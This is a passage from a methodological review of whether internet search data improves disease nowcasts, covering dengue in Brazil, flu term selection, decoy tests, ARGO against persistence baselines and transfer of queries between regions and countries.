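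Earlier versions of the data are not always available. *An open repository of real-time COVID-19 indicators* describes a public data service with an "as of" feature, which returns the figures as they stood on a past date. Aiken and colleagues repeated their evaluation of five outbreaks using official reports as originally released, with between 7 and 17 reports per outbreak. *Improved state-level influenza nowcasting in the United States leveraging Internet-based data* could not measure the effect of revisions because it had no unrevised state figures.

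Velichko and Mahmoud used a fixed copy of the COVID-19 data dated August 2024. This lets other researchers repeat the calculations, but a forecaster in 2021 would have seen different numbers.

### Dengue in Brazil, recorded week by week

Researchers can also build their own archive by saving the official figures every week. Xiao, Soares and colleagues (2025), in *Dengue nowcasting in Brazil by combining official surveillance data and Google Trends*, began doing this in March 2024. Brazilian dengue counts change a great deal after their first release because fewer than half of the cases are reported within a week and fewer than 90% within nine weeks.

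Xiao and colleagues took several dengue-related search terms from earlier work and compared them with national monthly cases from 2013 to 2023. "Sintomas dengue" (dengue symptoms) had a correlation of 0.93 with cases, and "dengue" had 0.90. The two terms had a correlation of 0.97 with each other, so using both would have added little. Xiao and colleagues kept only "dengue" because the data for the other term had many gaps.

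They then estimated weekly cases in each state from 3 March 2024 to 12 January 2025, a total of 46 weeks. Each week they trained their models on about three years of data, left out the latest four weeks of counts as too incomplete, and moved the window forward. They compared five methods:

- **Searches only:** a straight-line relation between cases and searches for "dengue".
- **Cases only:** a standard time-series model that predicts from earlier case counts, including those from the same season in previous years.
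- **Cases and searches:** the same time-series model with searches added.
- **InfoDengue:** the existing Brazilian system, which uses the usual pattern of reporting delays to estimate how many recent cases are still missing.
- **Last week's count:** the number reported for the previous week, with no correction.

The table gives the typical error (RMSE) in cases per week for 12 of the 26 states and districts with usable data. The last two rows count all 26.

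| State | Searches only | Cases only | Cases and searches | InfoDengue | Last week's count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazonas | 98 | 287 | 105 | 192 | 232 |
| Bahia | 4,198 | 10,546 | 6,040 | 8,771 | 5,148 |
| Ceará | 1,416 | 541 | 535 | 364 | 640 |
| Goiás | 3,623 | 218,082 | 342,330 | 2,652 | 5,833 |
| Mato Grosso do Sul | 501 | 546 | 494 | 1,997 | 834 |
| Minas Gerais | 12,942 | 13,416 | 12,789 | 10,837 | 34,615 |
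| Paraíba | 159 | 617 | 384 | 293 | 340 |
| Paraná | 5,110 | 10,276 | 10,646 | 3,103 | 11,464 |
| Rio de Janeiro | 1,903 | 6,045 | 2,069 | 8,469 | 4,372 |
| Santa Catarina | 6,097 | 4,932 | 4,798 | 5,460 | 9,197 |
| São Paulo | 31,150 | 27,932 | 45,086 | 37,002 | 63,895 |
| Sergipe | 123 | 123 | 73 | 431 | 135 |
| States with lowest RMSE | 12 | 1 | 3 | 10 | 0 |
| States with lowest percentage error | 17 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

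(The last row adds up to 27 because two methods tied in Santa Catarina.)

The model with only searches did best overall, but in Ceará its RMSE was almost four times InfoDengue's, and in four states it was worse than repeating last week's count. Its 95% ranges were sometimes too narrow, containing the true count in only 78% of weeks in Goiás and 80% in Bahia and Santa Catarina.

Adding searches to the time-series model reduced its error in 19 of the 26 states, but a model using searches alone had a lower error than the combined model in 17. The time-series models predicted four weeks ahead from the last counts they were given. In Goiás, their estimates were absurdly high, which Xiao and colleagues attribute to overfitting.

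In Rio de Janeiro, a second source of information proved useful when officials changed how they reported cases during the epidemic. InfoDengue greatly overestimated the number of cases in March and April because its model did not account for the change. The model that used only searches was not affected in the same way, and the local health ministry adopted it when the official data feeds failed.

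This is a clean test of the search term, since the data used to choose it ended before the test began. But almost any analyst would have tried the word "dengue", so the results provide little evidence about how well a more elaborate selection would work in later periods.

The test also covers less than one full season. Dengue outbreaks in Brazil usually run from January to May, so the test began partway through the exceptionally large epidemic of 2024 and stopped as the next season was starting. Including 26 states doesn't make up for this, because the test covers the same period in all of them.

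The counts also have two smaller problems. Leaving out four weeks removes the least complete counts, but those from five to nine weeks earlier were still somewhat too low when the models trained on them. Xiao and colleagues also define the true count as the number reported after 10 weeks in one part of the paper and after 15 weeks in another. The choice of definition could change the errors by several percent, too little to explain a difference like the one in Rio de Janeiro.

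### Choosing terms during a pandemic

The Brazilian study had only one term to test. In a fuller version of their work on pandemics, published in 2026, Mesquita and colleagues tracked a group of American flu terms over many years. They started with 42 terms and grouped them by the shape of their curves between March 2009 and the start of August 2010. The group that followed confirmed cases most closely had nine terms, including "flu symptoms" and "flu treatment".

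They then trained models on ordinary flu seasons after August 2010 and tested them on later ones. They did this six times, splitting the training and test data at each summer from 2013 to 2018. The nine terms gave the best results in four tests and tied with the full list in one. In the remaining test, a linear model did better with all 42 terms.

For comparison, Mesquita and colleagues drew 1,000 random sets of nine terms from the same pool for each test. The random sets' average R² ranged from 0.56 to 0.81 across the tests, while the chosen nine terms' R² ranged from 0.90 to 0.97. The chosen terms beat more than 90% of the random sets in five tests, but only about 60% in the last.

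The researchers assembled the pool after the last test season, partly from Google's related queries, so it may reflect hindsight. The random sets came from the same pool, so they had the same advantage. They were also the same size as the chosen set, so the chosen terms did not perform better merely because a shorter list makes a simpler model.

The six tests are probably not independent. Only the last one excluded the severe winter of 2017–18, which suggests that each test ran from its break to the end of the data in August 2019. If so, all six tests included the winter of 2018–19, and only the last covered a single season. The chosen terms had their smallest advantage in that last test.

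The nine pandemic terms had a smaller advantage over lists chosen by other methods than over random sets. Lasso performed about as well, and choosing by correlation sometimes did better. But those methods picked very different lists from year to year. When Mesquita and colleagues used correlation to find the shortest list that gave the best fit in training, the list contained 34 terms for one period and only "influenza a" for others. The main advantage of the pandemic terms was that the same list worked for years.

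The severe winter also exposed a weakness of random forests. A random forest predicts by averaging values from its training data, so it can't predict a peak higher than any in that data. Linear regression can, and it did better in all five tests that included that winter. The random forest did better only in the one test without that winter. An analyst who could test only on ordinary seasons might have wrongly chosen the random forest.

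For COVID-19, Mesquita and colleagues grouped 68 terms using data from March 2020 to May 2023, then tested models within the same period. The models trained on 12-week windows, and the linear version also used the previous four weeks of cases. Across 142 overlapping splits, the group of terms that followed cases most closely did better than the full list, though Mesquita and colleagues describe the gains as more modest than for flu. Accuracy depended heavily on where the split fell. Some models had an R² above 0.6, while others had values near zero or negative. A negative R² means a model did worse than always guessing the average.

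This design can show that a smaller group of similar terms makes a steadier model than all 68 together, but not that anyone could have found the right group at the time. Grouping terms by the shape of their search curves uses search data from the test weeks, though it doesn't use case counts directly. The researchers also identified the best group by comparing the groups with case counts over the full three years.

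The difference could be large, because searches for loss of smell and taste became much less predictive after early 2022, which nobody grouping terms in 2020 could have known. A fair test would regroup the terms at each date, using only the search and case data up to that date.

### Decoy tests

Even a careful replay can give a high score to search terms that match the disease only in their seasonal pattern. A decoy test measures how high that score can be by running the same procedure on data that can't contain a real link. If the decoys do almost as well as the real searches, the accuracy comes mostly from luck, shared seasonality or a flaw in the test.

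Bodnar and Salathé (2013), in *Validating Models for Disease Detection Using Twitter*, ran such a test on tweets. They collected about 239 million American tweets from the 34 weeks between October 2011 and May 2012, and selected those containing words such as "flu" or "cough". As decoys, they used tweets containing "zombie", "zed", "undead" or "living dead", and 1,000 artificial series made from sine waves of random length with added noise. They also used all the tweets, unfiltered. From each set of tweets, they took the weekly frequencies of the 1,000 most common words.

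They used ten-fold cross-validation with randomly assigned weeks and measured the correlation with CDC's national ILI figures:

| Model | Flu tweets | All tweets | Zombie tweets | Sine waves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single word or series | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Regression on all words or series | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| Support vector machine | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.88 |

Meaningless sine waves did better than tweets about flu when used in a support vector machine, a more flexible method than ordinary regression. In the simplest model, the best word from the zombie tweets did better than the best word from the flu tweets.

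Bodnar and Salathé chose the best word in each fold using only the training weeks. This did not prevent inflated accuracy, because the test weeks were scattered at random through a single season and most had training weeks on either side. Leaving out one region at a time didn't solve the problem either, because the regions had all gone through the same winter. In that test, the support vector machine's predictions had a correlation of 0.45 when it used flu tweets and 0.71 when it used sine waves.

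Flu tweets may still contain information about flu that this test could not detect. Bodnar and Salathé expected the zombie words to fail the next winter, but they had only one season of data and could not check.

A study with several seasons could put decoys through the whole rolling-origin procedure. The following is a proposal for doing so with five flu seasons:

1. Leave the search data as they are, but move each season of flu figures to a different year, keeping the calendar weeks in place. For example, the order 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 could become 3, 1, 5, 2, 4.
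2. Run the full replay on the false record, including the choice of terms and of how many to keep.
3. Repeat this for other orders. With five seasons, there are 44 orders that leave no season in its own year.
4. Compare the accuracy on the real record with the 44 false ones.

Flu still peaks in winter in the false records, so a query about spring training will do about as well as before. A query that tracks actual illness should do worse, because its high and low winters no longer match those in the flu figures. If the usual seasonal pattern accounts for 70% of the variation in flu, an estimate based only on that pattern can reach a correlation of √0.7, or 0.84, so a score of 0.86 on the real records would be only slightly better than the seasonal pattern alone. Shifting the flu figures by several months would not reveal this, because it would also break the seasonal match.

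Artificial search series can also serve as decoys. The analyst creates as many as there are terms in the real pool, with yearly cycles, slow drifts and week-to-week smoothness like those of real searches. Unlike the artificial series of Priedhorsky and colleagues, these must not contain any real ILI figures. The model chosen from this pool shows how accurate a model can be when it is selected from that many terms and none of them is connected with illness.

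Either test works only if the analyst can repeat every step of the selection. Suppose the pool is 100 terms that Google Correlate matched to the real flu figures. Google Correlate has since closed, so nobody can get the 100 best matches to a shuffled record. If the analyst ran only the later steps on the shuffled record, the real record would have an unfair advantage because the pool was chosen to match it. The decoy scores would then make the selection look safer than it was.

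Decoys can also catch programming errors. Challet and Bel Hadj Ayed recommend replacing first one input and then the other with random series, because a program that still appears to predict well must contain a mistake, such as a series shifted in the wrong direction. For a disease model, the flu figures should be replaced with independent random numbers that have no seasonal pattern or smoothness. Nothing can predict those, so any accuracy that persists over many runs points to a leak in the code.

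## Does search data beat a forecast made from past case counts?

Search data can beat a forecast made from past case counts, but usually by less than its correlation with the disease suggests. Disease levels change slowly, so the last official figure is a good estimate of the next one. From March 2009 to July 2015, CDC's weekly ILI percentage had a correlation of 0.961 with its own value a week earlier. Repeating the last CDC figure each week as a nowcast would have achieved that correlation without any search data.

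The persistence baseline predicts that this week's case count will equal last week's, so it is always a week late. If flu cases double in a week, the baseline misses the whole rise. The delay barely lowers its correlation with the actual counts, because a curve shifted by one week has nearly the same shape.

### Measuring skill

A model's skill is the proportion by which it reduces the error of a baseline:

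skill = 1 − (model's error / baseline's error)

A skill of 1 means the estimates are perfect, 0 means the model is as accurate as the baseline, and a negative value means it is worse. If repeating last week's figure misses by 0.50 percentage points on average and a search model misses by 0.40, the model's skill is 1 − 0.40/0.50, or 20%.

The percentage reduction in error depends on whether it is calculated from RMSE or mean squared error. A 20% lower RMSE means a 36% lower mean squared error, because 0.8² is 0.64. Djorno and colleagues used repaired search data to reduce squared error by 58% nationally and 24% across the states. In RMSE, those reductions are about 35% and 13%.

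A model that combines search data with past case counts can beat a forecast that repeats the latest count just by making better use of the past counts. To find out what the searches add, an analyst has to compare the model with the same model without search data.

### How ARGO combines searches with past counts

In 2015, Yang, Santillana and Kou, in *Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO*, put past ILI figures and search terms into one model. ARGO stands for "AutoRegression with GOogle search data", and an autoregression predicts a series from its own earlier values. The equation is

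y_t = μ + Σ α_j y_(t−j) + Σ β_i X_(i,t) + ε_t

where j runs from 1 to 52 and i from 1 to 100. Here y_t is the logit of ILI in week t, y_(t−j) is the same quantity j weeks earlier, and X_(i,t) is the logarithm of the search index for term i. With 52 past weeks, the model can use both the latest level and the level at the same time last year.

ARGO has more than 150 coefficients and refits them every week on only the latest 104 weeks of data. It can fit more coefficients than it has weeks of data because lasso sets most of them to zero. The short window lets the model drop a term when people's search habits change, but each fit covers only two winters. Yang, Kou and colleagues later used the same structure for dengue in five countries.

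To avoid choosing search terms with future data, Yang and colleagues gave Google Correlate only the ILI figures from January 2004 to 28 March 2009, and used the resulting 100 terms for estimates up to 22 May 2010. They then repeated the request with figures up to 22 May 2010 and used the new list for the remaining five years. The first list included "march vacation" and "basketball standings", although lasso often gave such terms no weight. The second list was mostly flu terms, probably because the 2009 pandemic peaked outside the usual flu season, which weakened the correlation between flu and seasonal searches such as those about basketball.

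The table compares ARGO with five alternatives. The second column gives the RMSE, in percentage points, of repeating last week's value, and the other columns give each model's RMSE as a multiple of that figure. "Past 3 weeks" is an autoregression on the three latest ILI figures.

| Period | Repetition (points) | Google Flu Trends | Santillana and colleagues | Past 3 weeks | Past 3 weeks and Google Flu Trends | ARGO |
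|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 pandemic | 0.600 | 0.773 | 0.833 | 0.813 | 0.580 | 0.640 |
| 2010–11 | 0.339 | 1.110 | 0.881 | 0.794 | 0.602 | 0.596 |
| 2011–12 | 0.163 | 3.023 | 2.027 | 1.051 | 1.382 | 0.807 |
| 2012–13 | 0.499 | 4.451 | 1.090 | 1.191 | 1.279 | 0.687 |
| 2013–14 | 0.350 | 0.986 | 0.446 | 0.969 | 0.993 | 0.306 |
| 2014–15 | 0.465 | 0.700 | 0.663 | 0.928 | 0.906 | 0.438 |
| Whole period | 0.348 | 2.216 | 0.915 | 0.957 | 0.912 | 0.608 |

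Over the whole period, ARGO had a skill of 39% relative to repetition and a correlation with ILI of 0.986. Google Flu Trends had a skill of −122% and a correlation of 0.875. Correlation could be misleading in single seasons. In 2012–13, Google Flu Trends and repetition had nearly the same correlation (0.926 and 0.924), but the error of Google Flu Trends was more than four times as large.

The ranking of the other models changed from season to season. Google Flu Trends did clearly better than repetition only in 2009 and 2014–15. The 2009 figure overstates the model's accuracy, because Google had trained the updated model on part of the pandemic. This may also explain why ARGO came second that year to a model that used Google's estimates. By 2014–15, Google was using CDC's figures in its model.

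ARGO's skill ranged from 19% in 2011–12 to 69% in 2013–14. The 2011–12 winter was very mild, and a forecast that just repeated the last reported value was off by only 0.163 points, which left ARGO little room to improve on it.

### How much of ARGO's skill came from searches?

On average, ARGO kept 14 of its 100 search terms each week, compared with 38 for the method of Santillana and colleagues. When a model already includes last week's ILI, a search term that only tracks the overall level of flu adds little.

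The remaining search terms seemed to help. The autoregression on three past weeks had a mean squared error 2.4 times that of ARGO, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.56 to 3.69. But the autoregression had no information about the time of year, so some of the difference may come from ARGO's use of older case counts. The state-level version of ARGO in *Improved state-level influenza nowcasting in the United States leveraging Internet-based data* beat a fairer baseline, an autoregression on 52 past weeks. But it also used electronic health records, so its advantage can't be credited to searches alone.

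The correlation between weekly changes in the estimates and weekly changes in ILI is better evidence. It was 0.436 for repeating last week's figure, 0.706 for Google Flu Trends and 0.758 for ARGO. Google's estimates were often far too high, but they followed weekly changes in flu better than last week's figure did. This suggests that searches contain information about the current week that past counts lack, and that a model can use it if something else keeps the estimates at the right level.

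Yang and colleagues also repeated the test with CDC's figures as first published, and the accuracy was essentially unchanged. The one remaining weakness is that they designed the model in 2015, when they could already see how most of the test seasons had turned out.

### Google Flu Trends against a single number

Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022), in *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence*, compared Google Flu Trends with repetition over the full period it ran, from March 2007 to August 2015. The mean absolute error was 0.20 percentage points for repetition and 0.38 for Google Flu Trends. Repetition was also more accurate in most weeks in all ten surveillance regions. Using the figure from the same time the year before gave an error of 0.73, because flu seasons differ so much.

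These errors are based on CDC's final figures, which nobody had at the time. With the figures as first released, the gap was smaller, but repetition still had a lower error (0.27) than Google Flu Trends (0.42).

The comparison also depends on which day of the week the estimate is made. CDC's reporting week ends on Saturday, and the agency publishes each week's figure on the following Friday. The repetition forecast for a week is therefore not available until the day before that week ends. Anyone who wanted an estimate on Wednesday would have had to repeat a figure from two weeks earlier.

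We can estimate how much worse that would be from the ARGO results. One week's change in ILI had a correlation of 0.436 with the next week's, so rises tend to continue. The typical change over two weeks is therefore √(2 × 1.436), or 1.69, times the typical change over one. That would raise the MAE of repetition from 0.20 to about 0.34, nearly as high as the 0.38 for Google Flu Trends.

In their *Reply to commentaries on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"* (2022), Katsikopoulos and colleagues tested a forecast that assumes the latest trend will continue. Their formula adds a fraction of last week's change to last week's figure. They estimated the best fraction as 0.44 from earlier data, so a rise from 3% to 4% would give a forecast of 4.44%. The formula reduced the mean absolute error only slightly.

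Katsikopoulos and colleagues argue that simple rules do well when conditions change quickly, because they don't depend on old data. The economist Castle objected, in *Commentary on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"*, that simplicity is not the same as adaptability. ARGO supports her objection, since it is far more complicated than repeating the last case count, but it adapts every week and its error was much lower. The failure of Google Flu Trends is therefore weak evidence about how useful searches can be in a better model.

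### Adding searches to a good forecast

In Preis and Moat's tests, adding Google Flu Trends to past flu levels always reduced the out-of-sample error. Paul, Dredze and Broniatowski (2014), in *Twitter Improves Influenza Forecasting*, found no such consistency when they used CDC's figures as first published. The table gives the MAE in percentage points:

| Model | 2011–12 | 2012–13 | 2013–14 |
|---|---|---|---|
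| Past ILI, as first published | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| The same, with Google Flu Trends | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| The same, with flu tweets instead | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Past ILI, final figures | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

Google's estimates improved the forecast in one season, made no difference in another and made it worse in the third. The last row shows how much revised data can improve a baseline. In 2011–12, testing on final figures would have halved the baseline's error and made it look much harder for search data to improve the forecast.

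Search data has less room to improve a more sophisticated baseline. In the second year of CDC's flu forecasting challenge, four of the seven competing models used internet data, but the best two did not. In *Even a good influenza forecasting model can benefit from internet-based nowcasts*, Osthus, Daughton and Priedhorsky (2019) started with a strong model that combined a simulation of how flu spreads with a statistical correction, using only data on influenza-like illness. Each week they used lasso to estimate the missing current figure from 573 Google queries, then added that estimate to the model's input.

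The nowcasts helped most with forecasts for the next few weeks, although some of those made in December and early January got worse. They did little to improve forecasts of the timing and height of the season's peak. The pattern was the same when Osthus and colleagues replaced the nowcasts with the true figures, as if the searches had been perfectly accurate. Knowing this week's level exactly helps a great deal in predicting next week's but much less in predicting a peak two months away, and no choice of search terms could overcome that limit.

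### Searches and other signals for COVID-19

In *Can auxiliary indicators improve COVID-19 forecasting and hotspot prediction?*, McDonald, Bien and colleagues (2021) ran a particularly careful test of whether extra signals improve a forecast made from past case counts. They predicted case rates 7 to 21 days ahead in 306 American hospital regions between June and December 2020. Their basic model used only the latest case rate and the rates one and two weeks earlier. They added one extra signal at a time, such as insurance claims, a survey on Facebook, or Google searches for loss of smell or taste. For each forecast date, they used the case counts available on that date.

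On average, the basic model and its extended versions all beat a forecast that repeated the latest case count, but the best reduced the error by only about 20%, and by about 10% at the longest range. Most of that reduction came from using past cases. Adding search data gave a modest improvement, though at short range the best insurance data helped more. But searches were the only signal that improved the average forecast while cases were rising, when a warning is most useful.

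McDonald and colleagues also checked whether any extra input would have helped. They replaced each signal with values drawn at random from its own history, and the improvement essentially disappeared.

The test favored the search data by treating it as available immediately, although in 2020 Google published it at least a week late, and not at all before September. But the search data was also at a disadvantage, because Google's privacy rules left an average of only 105 regions with data, and the researchers entered zeros for the rest.

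### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies still find that search data somewhat improves forecasts made from past case counts, but the benefit depends on the search term and on how researchers prepare the data. For example, Djorno and colleagues' repaired data helped in most states, but their unrepaired data improved the hospitalization forecasts in only four of 51 locations.

In Velichko and Mahmoud's COVID-19 forecasts, searches for "loss of smell" reduced the error, but searches for "covid test" increased the average error in predicting the share of tests that were positive, even though the term is obviously related to testing.

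Other studies measure only how closely searches agree with records of illness. *Evaluating Google Trends as a proxy for symptom incidence* (2025) compared English searches with symptoms recorded in a community study in the winter of 2023–24, and found that the timing, shape and number of peaks matched. The comparison doesn't depend on who goes to the doctor, but it doesn't show that searches would have given a better forecast than the previous week's figures.

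Mesquita and colleagues reached an R² of 0.90 to 0.97 for flu with searches alone, but a reader needs the R² from repeating last week's value to judge whether 0.90 is good. On the ILI series that ARGO estimated, repetition would have had an R² of about 0.92. The exact figure would differ for Mesquita and colleagues, who predicted confirmed cases.

### Choosing terms by what they add

If the finished model will include past counts, the analyst should judge each term by what it adds to them. The partial correlation measures this. It is the correlation between the term and this week's flu after removing from both whatever last week's figure explains:

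partial r = (r_xy − r_xz r_yz) / √[(1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²)]

Here x is the search term, y is this week's flu and z is last week's. Suppose that r_yz is 0.96, and compare two invented terms:

| | Correlation with this week's flu | Correlation with last week's flu | Partial correlation | Reduction in RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Term A | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.6% |
| Term B | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 23% |

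The last column is 1 − √(1 − partial r²). Term A would rank first by ordinary correlation, but it mostly repeats last week's official figure. Term B is noisier, but it responds to illness that the official figures don't yet include.

This approach also makes strong chance correlations less likely, because weekly changes in flu are much less alike from one week to the next than weekly levels are. If changes in both flu and a search term had a week-to-week correlation of 0.436, 128 weeks would be worth about 87 independent observations by Bartlett's formula. The best of 100 random terms would then typically reach a correlation of 0.27 with the changes in flu, compared with 0.68 in the earlier example, where 128 weeks of levels were worth only 12 observations. Real terms also have lower correlations when changes are used, because sampling noise makes up a larger part of changes than of levels.

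The analyst still has to choose the search terms using only the data from each training period. The baseline should also include the time of year. Otherwise, a query about baseball's spring training may improve the forecast only because it tracks the season, as seasonal queries seem to have done for Hansen and colleagues.

### When should searches help most?

Search data is most useful when official case counts arrive late. By the calculation above, when the delay is two weeks instead of one, the error from repeating the latest count is about 70% larger, while a search estimate is just as current. The results of Xiao and colleagues for dengue in Brazil fit this pattern, since repeating last week's incomplete count was never the most accurate method.

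Searches should also help when the trend in cases reverses, because past counts can't show a reversal until it has happened. Repeating the last count gave its largest error in the table during the 2009 pandemic, when ARGO's error was 36% lower. But ARGO's estimate was still too low at the start of May 2009, because the past counts pulled it towards the usual level for spring. ARGO corrected this the following week by giving more weight to searches.

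McDonald and colleagues found clearer gains from their extra signals for hospital regions than for whole states, so small areas may benefit more than large ones. They suggest that state case counts are less noisy, which makes the basic model harder to improve.

Sudden outbreaks also attract publicity, which can make searches least reliable when past counts are least useful. In the winter of 2012–13, a surge in searches led ARGO to miss the peak by a week, even with CDC's latest figures to correct its estimates.

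## Do queries chosen in one region work in another?

Queries chosen in one region often track the same disease in another, but the estimates tend to be less accurate than those from a model built locally. The queries may not work at all where few people are online. Search data would be most valuable in places with little disease surveillance, but analysts there have no case counts for choosing terms. Testing terms in a second region can also reveal a bad choice, because a term that matched flu by chance in the first region should fail in the second unless the same coincidence occurs there.

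### Three tests of transfer

A claim that queries "work" in a new region can rest on any of three tests:

| Test | What carries over | Use of local case counts | What success shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | Terms and weights | Checking only | The same searches mean the same level of illness in both regions, so the model could be used where there is no surveillance |
| Refitted weights | Terms | Fitting and checking | The terms follow the disease in both regions, though they may need a different scale |
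| Repeated selection | Only the procedure | Choosing, fitting and checking | The procedure finds useful terms in each region, but they may be different terms |

An analyst who applies a model unchanged to a new region should score it by the size of its errors, because correlation wouldn't show whether sick people there search, say, twice as often as those in the old region.

Google's American model used the same 45 queries and a single coefficient in all nine regions. Ginsberg and colleagues fitted that coefficient to all nine regions together, so the results don't show whether the model would work in a new region. During the fitting period, the correlations ranged from 0.80 to 0.96 across the regions. These correlations support the choice of queries but not the shared coefficient, because almost any positive coefficient would have given the same correlations in a model with only one input.

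The check on Utah came closer to a test in a new region, but Utah lies inside one of the nine regions, so the data used to choose the queries already included its searches. The correlation of 0.90 shows that the queries still worked in a smaller population, where search data are noisier, but not that they would have worked in Canada or Mexico.

### How much evidence do nine regions provide?

Ginsberg and colleagues argued that a random query is considerably less likely to fit nine regions than to fit one, but the difference depends on how similar the regions are. American regions have winter at the same time and share a school calendar, national news and a language, so a query that matches flu by coincidence in Ohio will probably match it in Georgia too.

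Suppose that a query's score in each of n regions is equally affected by luck, and that the luck in any two regions has a correlation of ρ. Averaging the scores then removes only as much luck as averaging this number of independent regions would:

effective number of regions = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If ρ is 0.8, nine regions are equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.8), or about 1.22, independent regions. Adding nine more regions of the same kind would raise this only to 1.23, and it could not exceed 1/0.8, or 1.25, however many were added.

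For a query unrelated to flu, ρ is roughly the correlation between flu levels in the two regions multiplied by the correlation between the query's search volumes in those regions. If both correlations are 0.9, ρ is about 0.8. A rare query has a lower ρ because much of the variation in its search volume is sampling noise, which differs from region to region. Requiring a query to fit in nine regions therefore screens out noisy queries better than it screens out queries that rise and fall across the whole country.

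The effect on Google's search can be estimated from the earlier example, with 50 million random queries and weeks worth 12 independent observations. The best query would typically reach a correlation of 0.95 in a single region. The table shows the best average over nine regions:

| Correlation of luck between regions | Effective number of regions | Best average correlation by chance |
|---|---|---|
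| 0 | 9 | 0.55 |
| 0.3 | 2.6 | 0.81 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 0.88 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.93 |

Nine independent regions would have given strong protection, since a meaningless query could hardly have averaged more than 0.55, but a correlation of 0.8 between the regions removes almost all of that protection. The 0.8 is illustrative, like the 12 observations, but even a correlation of 0.3 would remove most of the benefit.

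### The same dengue terms in 27 states

Refitting the weights in each region makes the test easier to pass, but the results can still vary widely within one country. In *Google Health Trends performance reflecting dengue incidence for the Brazilian states*, Romero-Alvarez, Parikh and colleagues (2020) compared one list of 19 Portuguese and English terms with weekly dengue incidence from 2011 to 2016. They fitted a separate regression in each of Brazil's 27 states, counting the federal district as a state.

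Only seven of the terms had search data in every state, and five had none anywhere. With all the terms available in each state, the adjusted R² (which allows for the number of terms) was 0.93 in São Paulo and 0.92 in Minas Gerais, but only 0.13 in Acre and 0.09 in Roraima. It exceeded 0.8 in 12 states. Nationally, it was 0.89, so a national test would not have shown that the terms were almost useless in some states.

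Romero-Alvarez and colleagues fitted and scored each model on the same weeks, so the good results may not hold in later years. The poor results are more informative, because if a regression can't match past cases in Roraima even with weights fitted to those cases, the terms are of little use there.

Internet access may explain why the fit varied between states, but its effect can't be separated from that of population size here. The number of internet users in a state, on a logarithmic scale, accounted for 62% of the variation in fit, and total population accounted for 61%. The two measures had a correlation of 0.98. A large population makes both search data and case counts less noisy, whatever share of people are online. Some states were also exceptions. Amazonas had few internet users but an adjusted R² of 0.85, while Bahia had many and an adjusted R² of only 0.65.

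### Choosing again in each country

Clemente, Lu and Santillana (2019), in *Improved Real-Time Influenza Surveillance*, used ARGO, the model that combines searches with past case counts, to estimate suspected flu in eight Latin American countries from 2012 to 2016. Where Google Correlate covered a country, they repeated the selection, using it to find terms that matched that country's own flu history in the training period. They refitted the weights every week.

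Adding searches reduced the error (RMSE) in six of the eight countries, compared with a model using only the past 52 weeks of flu data. The error fell by 33% in Brazil, 24% in Mexico, about 16% in Peru and 9% in Chile. Searches did not help in Uruguay or Bolivia. Google Flu Trends, which had also covered these countries, did much worse than ARGO in all of them.

ARGO improved most consistently in countries where Google Correlate was available, and Clemente and colleagues inferred that the best queries are specific to each country. That may be true, but the countries also differed in the quality of their flu data. Uruguay was missing many weeks of counts, while Brazil, Mexico and Peru reported every week. Using Mexico's search terms in Peru, and Peru's in Mexico, would have been a more direct test.

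Whether queries transfer may also depend on the disease. *Global Disease Monitoring and Forecasting with Wikipedia* used visits to Wikipedia articles instead of searches, and gave pairs of countries a transferability score based on the articles they had in common. For influenza, the scores ranged from 0.44 for Poland and the United States to 0.81 for Japan and Thailand. The one pair for dengue scored 0.39, and the pairs for tuberculosis and HIV scored between −0.20 and 0.19. The scores were meant to show whether transfer was feasible and don't measure the accuracy of any transferred estimate.

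### Moving a flu model abroad

A country without surveillance can't refit weights or repeat a selection, so it needs a model from somewhere else. Zou, Lampos and Cox (2019), in *Transfer learning for unsupervised influenza-like illness models from online search data*, developed a way to move one across languages:

1. **Build a model in the source country.** They kept American queries that were close in meaning to "flu" and "fever" and had a correlation above 0.3 with ILI, then fitted Elastic Net. They did not allow negative weights, which made the American model worse but the transferred one better.
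2. **Pair the queries.** For each American query, they looked for the best match among thousands of queries from the target country.
3. **Move the weights.** The matched query received the American query's weight.

They scored each possible pair by combining two kinds of similarity:

score = γ × (similarity in meaning) + (1 − γ) × (similarity in timing)

where γ lies between 0 and 1. They measured meaning with word embeddings. To compare English with French or Spanish, they used a set of known translations to rotate one language's embeddings until they lined up with the other's. They also adjusted for foreign queries that resembled too many American ones. Similarity in timing was the correlation between the two queries' search volumes, after shifting one of them by up to six weeks, because flu seasons don't start everywhere at once. Neither measure uses the target country's case counts.

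Zou and colleagues tested the method on France, Spain and Australia because these countries have good surveillance, which let them check the estimates. They predicted each of the four seasons up to August 2016 after training on the five seasons before it. The table gives the RMSE in each country's own units. For "Random pairs", they kept the matched queries but shuffled the pairings, so most queries got the wrong weight.

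| Country | Best γ | Random pairs | Transferred model | Model trained locally | Increase over local model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 0.5 | 101.8 | 52.2 | 42.3 | 23% |
| Spain | 0.2 | 47.2 | 32.3 | 30.6 | 6% |
| Australia | 0.9 | 30.1 | 25.6 | 21.8 | 17% |

The transferred models came reasonably close to the local ones. Zou and colleagues put the overall increase in RMSE at 21.6%, although the three countries' figures average about 15%. The correlations with official figures were between about 0.92 and 0.96, but random pairs also had correlations of 0.87 to 0.91, because any set of flu-related queries will rise in winter. Careful pairing mainly made the size of the estimates more accurate.

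Two features of the test would be hard to reproduce in a country with no surveillance. Zou and colleagues report results for the best γ in each country, which an analyst could find only by comparing the estimates with case counts. They acknowledge that setting γ automatically is an unsolved problem, though a γ of 0.5 did better than meaning or timing alone. They also standardized the flu figures, because countries measure flu differently. Converting a standardized estimate back to French or Spanish units requires the average and spread of the local figures. Without those, an analyst could tell from the model that flu was unusually high but not how many people had it.

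### Finding the equivalent of a search term

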